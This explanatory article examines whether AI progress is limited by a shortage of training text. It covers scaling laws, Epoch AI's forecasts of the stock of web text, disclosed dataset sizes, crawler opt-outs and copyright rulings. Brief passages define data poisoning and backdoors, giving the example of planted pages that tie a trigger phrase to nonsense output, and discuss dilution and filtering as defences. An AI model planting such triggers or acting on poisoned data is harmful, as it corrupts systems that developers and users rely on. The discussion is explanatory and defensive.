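# Whether AI progress is limited by a shortage of training data or by data poisoning

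## What would it mean for AI to run out of training data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people have written. Developers gather web pages, books, news articles and computer code, and software splits the text into units called tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words. The supply of such text is finite, while the computing power that developers can use for training keeps growing. Whether this will hold back AI depends on how much data training needs and which kind of data is short.

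Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict text.

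Post-training is the later stages of training, which make the pretrained model useful to people. Developers train the model on demonstrations of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is scored on them. Pretraining needs bulk text, while post-training needs demonstrations and tasks, so a developer can run short of one kind of data and still have plenty of the other.

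### How data enters the scaling law

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out to measure how much text pretraining needs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results:

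L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that come next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, and it stays above zero because language is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the loss added by using a model of limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks as the number of tokens grows.

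Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their findings. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size trained on that much data, the formula gives a size term of about 0.08, a data term of about 0.16 and a total loss of about 1.94. Doubling the data divides the data term by two to the power 0.28, or about 1.21, which cuts it by about 18%. The total loss falls by only 0.03, or 1.5%. Each further doubling cuts the remaining data term by another 18%, and halving the term takes about twelve times as much text.

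Small differences in loss can still matter. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used the same amount of computation as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss about 0.06 higher for Gopher than for Chinchilla. Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions across 57 subjects, while Chinchilla scored 67.6%.

In the formula, running out of data means that D can no longer grow. The data term then stays fixed, and extra computation can only enlarge the model and shrink the size term. With 1.4 trillion tokens, no model, however large, would get below a loss of about 1.85. Gains from pretraining would shrink gradually, because a bigger model can still learn more from the same text. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of this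 kind. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 768 billion tokens, little more than half of Chinchilla's data. It outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks but used about five times as much computation. By the paper's calculation, a 140-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens would have been a better use of that computation. On this evidence, the first effect of a text shortage is that each improvement takes more computation.

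The published constants need a correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from one of the original charts. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed. Their data exponent is about 0.37, so doubling the data cuts the data term by about 22%. The difference from the original estimate is modest for one doubling but grows over many, so long extrapolations should use the newer constants. Both versions are based on models trained on nearly all of their text only once, so neither describes what happens when a model trains on the same text repeatedly.

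### Why demand for text keeps rising

The computation needed for a training run depends on the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss. Before 2022, developers used most of their extra computation to make models larger, partly because Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that developers with ten times the computation use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and the much larger Gopher were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

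Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit gave about the same ratio, whereas the faulty constants had implied about 70. The table gives the original projections.

| Parameters | Computation, relative to Gopher | Tokens for compute-optimal training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1/4,761 | 20.2 billion |
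| 67 billion | 1 | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 221 | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 22,516 | 216.2 trillion |

A hundredfold increase in computation thus requires about ten times as much text. Chips and data centres can multiply in a few years, but the web grows more slowly, which is why people worry that training text will run out.

Developers often use more text than the table suggests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users must also pay to run the model, and a small model is cheaper to run. Many developers therefore choose overtraining, which means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. They accept less efficient training in return for a smaller model.

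### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

The formula counts tokens, but a developer can have trillions of them and still lack the data a task requires. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on whether data limits would hold back self-improving AI systems, distinguishes three kinds of shortage and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley.

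A shortage of quantity means that the developer needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more articles like those in Wikipedia or more programming exercises of the same difficulty.

A shortage of quality means that the existing data covers the right skills but demonstrates them poorly. For example, a collection of mathematics answers may be full of errors and skipped steps, when the developer needs worked solutions by experts. Removing the worst material also raises quality, but it leaves less text.

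A shortage of coverage means that the dataset lacks some knowledge or skill. Forethought gives the example of financial modelling in Excel. A developer may have many finished spreadsheets but no step-by-step record of how an analyst builds one. Operating factory machines is another example, since much of what a worker knows may not appear on any web page.

The scaling law has a variable for the quantity of data, but none for its quality or coverage. Quality affects how much a developer gains from each token. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Gaps in coverage may not show up in the loss, because the loss is an average over the kind of text the developer has collected. A model could keep getting better at predicting web pages while learning nothing about the factory. These shortages therefore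 have different remedies. Another trillion tokens from discussion forums might ease a shortage of quantity, but they would not teach a model the Excel analyst's method, which a few thousand screen recordings might.

### Model collapse and data poisoning

Discussions of running out of data often bring in model collapse, which has a different cause. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can follow when developers train successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones. If each generation reproduces common phrases and well-known facts more readily than rare ones, the rare ones gradually disappear. A developer facing collapse may have plenty of text, because the problem is where the text came from.

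In data poisoning, someone deliberately places material in the training data to change how a model behaves. An attacker might publish pages in which a particular phrase always precedes nonsense, hoping that a model trained on them will produce nonsense whenever a user types the phrase. A planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger is called a backdoor. Poisoning hardly changes the total number of tokens, so the dataset looks as healthy as before by that measure.

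A shortage can still make both model collapse and data poisoning more likely. A developer that has used up its best human text may turn to synthetic data (training data that a model has written or altered) or accept websites it would once have rejected. But a shortage doesn't prove that models are collapsing, and a successful poisoning attack isn't evidence of how much text is left.

### Claims that the data has run out, and denials

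The best-known warning about a shortage of training data came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. The Decoder reported that he warned of "peak data" and explained that "we have but one internet". In CEOInterviews' transcript, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and predicted that pretraining as the field knows it will end, because computation keeps growing and data does not. His claim is mainly about the quantity of public human text. In the news report that Low (2024) republished, he allowed that existing data can still take AI further.

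Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, went further a month later. "The cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training," he said in a January 2025 interview, adding that this happened "basically last year". Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, reports that Musk then discussed synthetic data, which he expected to increase hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. He compared using synthetic data to a model writing an essay and grading it itself. How much human text is left and whether machine-written text is a good substitute are separate questions that need separate evidence. Musk's quoted remarks contain no estimate of the stock of text, and Epoch AI's forecast put exhaustion later than he did.

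ArnoldIT's *AI and Data Exhaustion* (2025) relays a report in The Independent that Neema Raphael, chief data officer at the bank Goldman Sachs, had told a podcast, "We've already run out of data." Raphael works outside the laboratories that train the leading models, so the remark shows how widely the idea had spread more than it adds to the evidence.

Rogelberg quotes two researchers who worked on the Epoch AI forecast. Tamay Besiroglu called the limit "a serious bottleneck", while his colleague Pablo Villalobos doubted that "anyone is panicking at the large AI companies". These remarks are compatible, since a constraint can be serious and still leave companies time to work around it.

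In *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, OpenMined estimates that developers have used less than 0.01% of the world's data to train, test and run AI. The rest includes health records, company files, scientific measurements and people's conversations with chatbots. OpenMined builds networks for gaining access to private data, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its estimate covers data of every sort, much of which may be useless for training a language model. It also counts retrieval, in which a system fetches web pages while answering. Retrieval gives a model new facts to work with, but the model does not learn from them as it does in training.

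OpenMined still concedes that no other public collection is as rich as the web, so its position is closer to Sutskever's than the headlines suggest. Sutskever meant public text in bulk, while OpenMined mostly means private records, which could fill gaps in coverage if their owners agreed to share them.

### The case against a data limit, in five premises

The argument that data will not impose a lasting limit on AI progress has five premises, though people who hold this view seldom state them all in one place. Four concern supply, and if one of these is false, another may partly compensate. For example, if little unused text remains, machine-written text might make up for the shortage. The fifth premise concerns poisoning, and the other four cannot compensate if it is false, because an attacker could poison a plentiful supply as well as a scarce one.

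1. Enough text remains. Developers have not yet used all the useful public text, and they can obtain a good part of what is private.

2. Text can be reused. A model can profit from reading the same documents several times, so the number of tokens in a training run can exceed the number that people have written. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, start from the observation that computation is growing much faster than web text, and look for ways to get more from a fixed amount of it.

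3. Models can write more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that the problem would be manageable once a model was good enough to produce good synthetic data, according to Rogelberg. Supporters need the new text to teach a model something it would not have learned from the human originals alone.

4. Graded tasks can replace text. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a calculation gives the known answer, and a model can learn from the resulting score without any human-written solution. IEEE Spectrum reports that laboratories are investing billions in reinforcement learning environments, simulated task settings in which a model acts and is graded.

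5. Poison is diluted or filtered out. An attacker's pages make up a tiny share of a dataset with trillions of tokens, and ordinary cleaning removes many of them. For this to work as a defence, the harm must depend on the poisoned share of the data, or else the filters must catch nearly every page that matters.

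## How much human text is there, and when would training use it all?

Whether enough text remains depends on how much usable text people have written and how fast training runs are growing. Researchers at Epoch AI have tried to measure both. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) forecast that language models will use the full supply of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. In an earlier version with the same title, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) had expected high-quality text to run out around 2024.

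In these forecasts, "full use" is reached when a single training run would need as much public human text as exists, so that such text could no longer raise D in the scaling law. Training does not use up the text, so later models can learn from the same pages.

### Counting the web

Nobody can count the text on the web directly, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated three overlapping stocks of it. The first is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers build their datasets. The second is the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. The third is the whole web, which also includes pages that search engines cannot reach, such as most of Facebook.

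| Stock of text | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | Range (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

To estimate the size of the indexed web, the team measured how often certain words occur in a large sample of cleaned web pages and compared that with the number of results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one in a thousand pages in the sample and Google reports 250 million results for it, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from a hundred words had a median of 250 billion pages and ranged from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl has only about 75 billion distinct addresses. With 510 trillion tokens on 250 billion pages, the average page would have about 2,000 tokens, or 1,600 words.

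Villalobos and colleagues discuss weak points in this method. Google's programming interface, which they used, reports about twice as many results as its public search page for the same words. Their sample may also contain too much English. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one outside survey found that English makes up around 20% of web content. If the survey is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times as large as they estimated.

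To estimate how much text the whole web holds, the team modelled the number of people online each year, assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, and added up the yearly totals. Much of this text is private, and including it would delay the date when training uses all the text by only about a year and a half.

The web also grows slowly. Google's index has fluctuated for a decade without a clear upward trend, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, or because Google limits the size of its index. In a separate 2024 analysis of what could limit AI training, Epoch AI expected the indexed web to grow by 50% by 2030. The amount of text in a training run can grow that much in well under a year.

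### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or near-copies of other pages. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that between 10% and 40% of the indexed web is good enough for training, which leaves between 51 trillion and 204 trillion of its 510 trillion tokens as distinct, usable text. Epoch AI notes that the makers of FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered web pages, kept about 15% of their tokens.

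Villalobos and colleagues then raised the figure to allow for training on the same text more than once, which they estimated multiplies the stock by two to five. They put this "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

A rough calculation gives the same figure. If 20% of the indexed web is usable, that leaves about 100 trillion tokens, and if repeating text in training triples the effective amount, the effective stock is about 300 trillion. Roughly two-thirds of the stock in the forecast therefore comes from repeating text. If repetition added nothing, the effective stock would be about 100 trillion tokens, the bottom of the published interval.

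### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of how much text training runs will use. One extends the historical growth in dataset sizes. The other is the amount of text a compute-optimal model would need, given the expected growth in computation.

The second projection rests on a short formula. Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so the total computation is C = 6ND. With 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D/20, and substituting this gives C = 6D²/20. Solving for the number of tokens gives:

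D = sqrt(20C/6)

For a run of 5e28 FLOP (a 5 followed by 28 zeros), the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens. The model would have about 20 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach a run of this size in 2028, and they treat 400 trillion tokens as roughly the whole effective stock. Their summary rounds the stock to 300 trillion, which would be enough for a run of 2.7e28 FLOP. If computation grows fourfold each year, developers would reach that smaller size about five months sooner.

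As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used in a training run was 5e26 FLOP. The formula gives about 41 trillion tokens for a run of that size, a tenth of the effective stock. The true number of tokens would be lower if part of the computation was used for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI found that training computation has been growing about fourfold a year, so the amount of text needed for compute-optimal training doubles each year. The table starts from the 2025 estimate and also shows the result of fivefold annual growth.

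| September of | Text needed if computation grows 4x a year (trillion tokens) | Text needed if computation grows 5x a year (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 41 | 41 |
| 2026 | 82 | 91 |
| 2027 | 163 | 204 |
| 2028 | 327 | 456 |
| 2029 | 653 | 1,021 |

Demand reaches 400 trillion tokens around the start of 2029 with fourfold growth, or in the summer of 2028 with fivefold growth. Both dates are close to the median that Villalobos and colleagues published a year before the 2025 estimate.

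A tenfold difference in the amount of text would move the date it runs out by only a little more than three years. If the effective stock were 100 trillion tokens, fourfold growth would use it all by about the beginning of 2027. If it were 1,000 trillion, the date would be the spring of 2030. The date also depends heavily on how fast computation grows. If the money or electricity for larger runs ran short, the text would last longer.

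After a training run had used the whole stock, developers could still enlarge their models. Villalobos and colleagues calculated the effect for a stock of 300 trillion tokens, using the corrected scaling-law constants. The larger models could improve as much as they would from up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, but this would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. They thought this could sustain progress, at a falling rate, for another three to six years before it levelled off.

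They also expected developers to find ways around the limit. Better methods were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance by about 60% a year, partly because models were learning more from the same data. They forecast that public human text will stop being enough on its own, not that AI progress will end.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 version has become the standard example of a failed prediction about data. In it, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of high-quality text separately from that of all other text. They defined high-quality text as text that had passed some test of usefulness. This included books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia, open-source code and web pages that readers had recommended.

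They estimated the size of several of these categories directly. Digitised books, for example, came to between 620 billion and 1.8 trillion words, and scientific papers to between 600 billion and 1 trillion. Books, papers and code made up about 30% to 50% of the best training datasets of the time, so the team scaled up the total to account for the rest. This gave 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or about 11 trillion tokens. The largest training datasets already held about 2 trillion words and were doubling roughly every 16 months. Training would use all the high-quality text by early 2024 under one projection of demand and by mid-2024 under the other.

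The paper gave much later dates for lower-quality text, with medians of 2032 and 2040. News coverage simplified the forecast. Fortune (2024) described it as a cutoff in 2026, a year closer to the forecast's outer limit than to its median.

Villalobos and colleagues explain that two findings from 2023 raised the estimate. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered ordinary web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers. Because there is far more web text, this increased the estimated stock about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models could benefit from several passes over the same data, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

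Together these changes made the estimated stock 10 to 25 times as large. If demand doubles every year, an increase of that size delays the date when the text runs out by 3.3 to 4.6 years, which accounts for the projection moving from 2024 to 2028. The estimate grew because researchers had changed their minds about which text was worth using and how often, not because people had written ten times as much.

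The first forecast came true in one respect when Meta released Llama 3 in 2024. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 11 trillion tokens of high-quality text in the 2022 estimate. Training did not stall, because developers had learned to use text that the forecast had left out. The 2028 date could also pass without a stall, since better filters could make more of the web usable. But the 2024 estimate already assumes that up to 40% of the indexed web is usable, so even making every page usable would multiply that share by only 2.5, enough for a little over a year of growth.

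### Overtraining brings the date forward

The calculation so far assumes 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers use more. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio. To see how far this could go, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple economic model of an AI company that sets its AI's size, amount of training text and price to maximize profit. They assumed that customers buy more when the AI is better and less when it is more expensive.

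The best number of training tokens per parameter depends heavily on how customers respond to price. If a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1.1%, the company should train close to the compute-optimal ratio. If it cuts demand by 2%, the company should use about five times as many tokens per parameter so that it can charge less. If customers respond more strongly to both price and quality, the factor rises to about 100.

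Fivefold overtraining moves the date of full use from 2028 to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining moves it to 2025. Fivefold overtraining raises the formula's tokens per parameter from 20 to 100, which multiplies the amount of text by the square root of five, or about 2.2. That is a little more than one year's growth in demand. The researchers call their model simplified, and the demand figures are assumptions, so the 2025 date shows what heavy overtraining would imply and is not their main forecast.

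### What developers have disclosed

The forecast can be checked against technical reports on openly released models, several of which give the number of training tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, reports 15.5 trillion. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports 28.5 trillion, including 27 trillion in the main pretraining stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion for the larger of two models and 32 trillion for the smaller.

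In 2024 Epoch AI put the largest known training datasets at about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's figure, roughly two years later, is about double that, but fourfold annual growth in computation would have quadrupled it. On this limited evidence, disclosed datasets are growing more slowly than the projection.

If about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text are usable, 33 trillion is about a third of them. It is about 8% of an effective stock of 400 trillion tokens, which counts repeated readings of the same text. Both fractions are approximate, since a token count can include repeated passes and synthetic data.

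Counts from different developers are not strictly comparable either, because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues found that several common tokenizers produced similar numbers of tokens for the same English web pages, but newer ones can differ more. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens with a tokenizer that can combine several words into one token. It estimates that other tokenizers would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

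*GLM-5* describes two ways the model's developers found more text. They trained a classifier to pick out pages with useful knowledge from material that their other filters had rated as medium or low in quality. They also gathered newer copies of public code collections and more web pages containing code, which increased the amount of distinct code by 28%. Both steps suggest that usable text was still available in early 2026, although the first involved searching through lower-quality material.

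The biggest gap in this record is the size of closed developers' datasets. Villalobos and colleagues point out that the reports on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra give no dataset size, and the companies behind the leading closed models still do not publish one. Those companies also do much larger training runs. DeepSeek's figures imply that pretraining its larger model took about 1e25 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the largest published estimate for a training run. If any developer is close to using the whole stock of text, it is probably one that does not disclose its data.

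### What sparse models do to the ratio

All three of these developers build sparse models, which complicate the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, divides most of its parameters into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token uses are called active. The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, so a developer can make the model much larger without needing much more computation to train it.

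| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |

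DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on almost exactly the old ratio of 20 tokens per parameter if all its parameters are counted, but on 34 times that ratio if only active parameters are counted. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio from dense models, in which all parameters are active, so their result doesn't establish which count to use for a sparse model. The figures in the table don't show which ratio gives a sparse model the lowest loss, because they also reflect developers' other choices, such as making models cheap to run.

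The active parameters matter more for forecasting demand, because the formula starts from computation. The formula gives 5.7 trillion tokens for a dense model with the computation DeepSeek used for its Pro model, and DeepSeek used almost six times as many. Sparse models therefore need more text for each unit of computation.

Sparse models could bring the date of full use forward. If a developer used 5e26 FLOP on a sparse model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters, it would need about 240 trillion tokens, more than half of the effective stock. If training compute grew fourfold a year from September 2025, demand would have passed 400 trillion tokens by the middle of 2026. There is no public evidence of a dataset near that size. A developer short of text could also make more of its parameters active and train on fewer tokens, but the model would cost more to run. For sparse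 models, the date given by the old ratio is best treated as a late estimate, and the true date depends on how developers respond as text becomes scarce.

### Images, video and audio

Developers could also train on the web's many pictures and videos, but these are hard to convert into a number of tokens. A model can use hundreds of tokens to represent an image, though much of that is redundant. One study suggested that an image contains at least as much information as about three tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues chose a value in between, 30 tokens per image, and used the same value for each second of video.

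People take roughly two trillion pictures a year. At 30 tokens each, ten years of pictures come to several hundred trillion tokens, about the same as the indexed web. For video, the researchers started from YouTube, where users upload about a trillion seconds a year. They estimated ten years of uploads at 100 trillion tokens and all online video at about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion). But their stated assumptions give 300 trillion for YouTube and about 4 quadrillion in total, so the published estimates seem too low by a factor of three or four.

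Villalobos and colleagues argued that images and video would not change the forecast much because the amounts are similar to that of text. The higher video figure weakens this conclusion somewhat but does not overturn it. With that figure, text, images and video together would be about ten times as large as the indexed web. If all of it were as useful as text, which is a generous assumption, the supply would last a little over three years longer if demand doubled every year.

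Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used a different method and estimated a smaller addition. It estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these add roughly 400 trillion tokens. Publicly available audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion at most. With images and video included, developers could do training runs about ten times larger than with text alone. If training computation grows fourfold a year, it increases tenfold in about 20 months.

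After allowing for quality, repeated passes and different ways of encoding images, Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens of all kinds would be available by 2030, a 50-fold range. The top of that range requires several favourable assumptions at once, including 100 tokens for each image or second of video and a tenfold gain from ten passes over the data. Villalobos and colleagues allowed at most a fivefold gain from repeating text.

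It is easier to make more video than to write more text. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if all of them ran continuously for a year, they would record about a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. Most of that video would show little happening. Scientific instruments in astronomy and genomics also generate enormous amounts of data, but the data are noisy and repetitive.

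It is uncertain how much any of this data helps a language model. Some experiments have found that combining speech with text improves performance, and developers can transcribe the speech in videos and train on it as text. But people speak only about 100 to 160 words a minute, so transcription yields far less than the 30 tokens a second in the estimate. Images and video may fill gaps in what a model learns from text, by teaching it to recognise objects or operate a computer screen, but they would not replace the books, articles and code from which it learns to write and reason.

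## How much of the text can developers obtain?

Estimates of the stock of public text include text whose owners don't let AI developers use it. Many owners object to this use, some by asking developers not to crawl their websites and others by suing over copying. A large amount of text is also in private messages and closed apps, where developers cannot easily collect it.

### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

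Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and save copies. OpenAI gathers training data with a crawler called GPTBot, and Common Crawl uses one called CCBot. A website's owner can publish a robots.txt file that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each may visit, but this is a request that crawlers can ignore.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a grass-roots group that audits AI datasets, studied how these requests changed over time across about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training datasets (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024, *Consent in Crisis*). The researchers took the 2,000 domains that contributed the most tokens to each dataset, about 3,950 in all after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 domains chosen at random. They used a web archive to collect monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt from January 2016 to April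 2024. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if the file barred at least one AI-related organisation from the whole site.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets came from restricted domains. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and almost 45% of the tokens from large news sites were restricted.

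These figures overstate what any one developer would lose, because a domain counted as restricted if it barred even one organisation. In the largest domains of one dataset, the owners barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the tokens, Anthropic from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%. However, between 45% and 55% of all tokens came from sites whose terms of service restricted use of their content. Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms.

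Newer surveys show that ordinary websites still rarely opt out of AI training. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Between 0.7% and 3.8% had opted out, depending on the country. Popular sites refuse more often, but estimates differ, so the share is quite uncertain. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot in late summer 2025. For the top 10,000 sites, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* gives 16.8% for GPTBot and 17.8% for CCBot, after correcting an error that had made both figures too high. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, says in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that about 40% of popular sites are closed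 to AI crawlers, though two-thirds of those block all crawlers without naming any AI company.

News publishers block AI crawlers the most. Tobitt's *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler in January 2026. In a similar count two years earlier, 61 of 106 sites blocked an AI crawler. Smaller publishers block them less often. Daily Maverick's *‘Extraction without compensation’* (2026) describes a survey of 263 South African news sites in which only 30.4% blocked any AI crawler. The survey's suggested explanation is that smaller outlets lack technical staff and depend more on Google for readers.

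According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that obeyed all these restrictions would therefore lose a larger share of reliable reporting than of misinformation.

It is hard to tell how many developers obey robots.txt. The analytics firm TollBit found that 30% of visits by AI bots in late 2025 violated it, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. The worst offender was a crawler that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, so the figure is weak evidence about the collection of training data. The law also varies by jurisdiction. European Union law lets developers mine text unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs.

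Opt-outs could spread quickly because many site owners never write their own robots.txt. Lawenda found that the default settings of web platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list. When a platform opted its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites stayed opted out, but when customers had to switch the setting on themselves, at most 2.1% did. A few large platforms could therefore opt out far more of the web than individual owners have so far.

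### What a model loses without those sites

A site's request that AI crawlers stay away does not remove copies made earlier, and Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much text developers would lose if they applied these requests retroactively. They took FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web dataset, and removed every document from sites that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%.

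Fan and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. The model trained without the refusing sites averaged 42.8 on ten general tests, and the other model averaged 42.5. Also removing 1,158 news publishers cut about another 4% of the tokens but hardly changed the result. They think this is because other sites republish news articles or repeat the same facts.

The losses were in specialised knowledge. Models trained without the refusing sites were worse at recalling facts usually found in tables and lists and at rejecting false claims, and a further experiment found a loss in medical knowledge. This is consistent with a shortage of text on particular subjects. The experiment could not measure the effect of having too little text overall, because both models trained on 100 billion tokens and neither ran out.

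*Apertus* (2025) describes the full release of an open model that also used this approach. Its developers retroactively removed text from sites that refused crawling, and lost more text in English than in other languages.

### What copyright law allows

In the United States, a developer can copy copyrighted work without permission if a court considers the copying fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

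In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on the use of books to train language models. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use in a case against Meta. According to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), he warned that authors might win a better-developed case by showing that AI output dilutes the market for their books.

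Pirating books has been expensive for Anthropic. *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training* (Lee, 2025) quotes Judge Alsup's finding that the company had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies. In July 2026 a judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (Associated Press, 2026, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*). If a typical book has 80,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, Anthropic is paying about three cents per token. A trillion tokens would cost $30 billion at that rate. But the payment compensates authors for piracy, so it is a poor guide to the price of a licence.

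However, the Third Circuit, the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, ruled against a developer on September 29, 2026. The company, ROSS, had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a rival search tool. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* reports that the court rejected ROSS's fair-use defence, partly because the copying harmed a developing market for licensing the summaries as training data. The court distinguished ROSS's tool, which returned passages from existing judgments, from models that generate new text.

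Both California judges had refused to count lost licence fees as harm. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, finds the appeals court's reasoning hard to reconcile with theirs. If other courts apply that reasoning to language models, developers may have to pay for much more of their text. News publishers' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft could test this. As of early November, the court in those cases had not yet ruled on OpenAI's request to declare pretraining on news articles fair use, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

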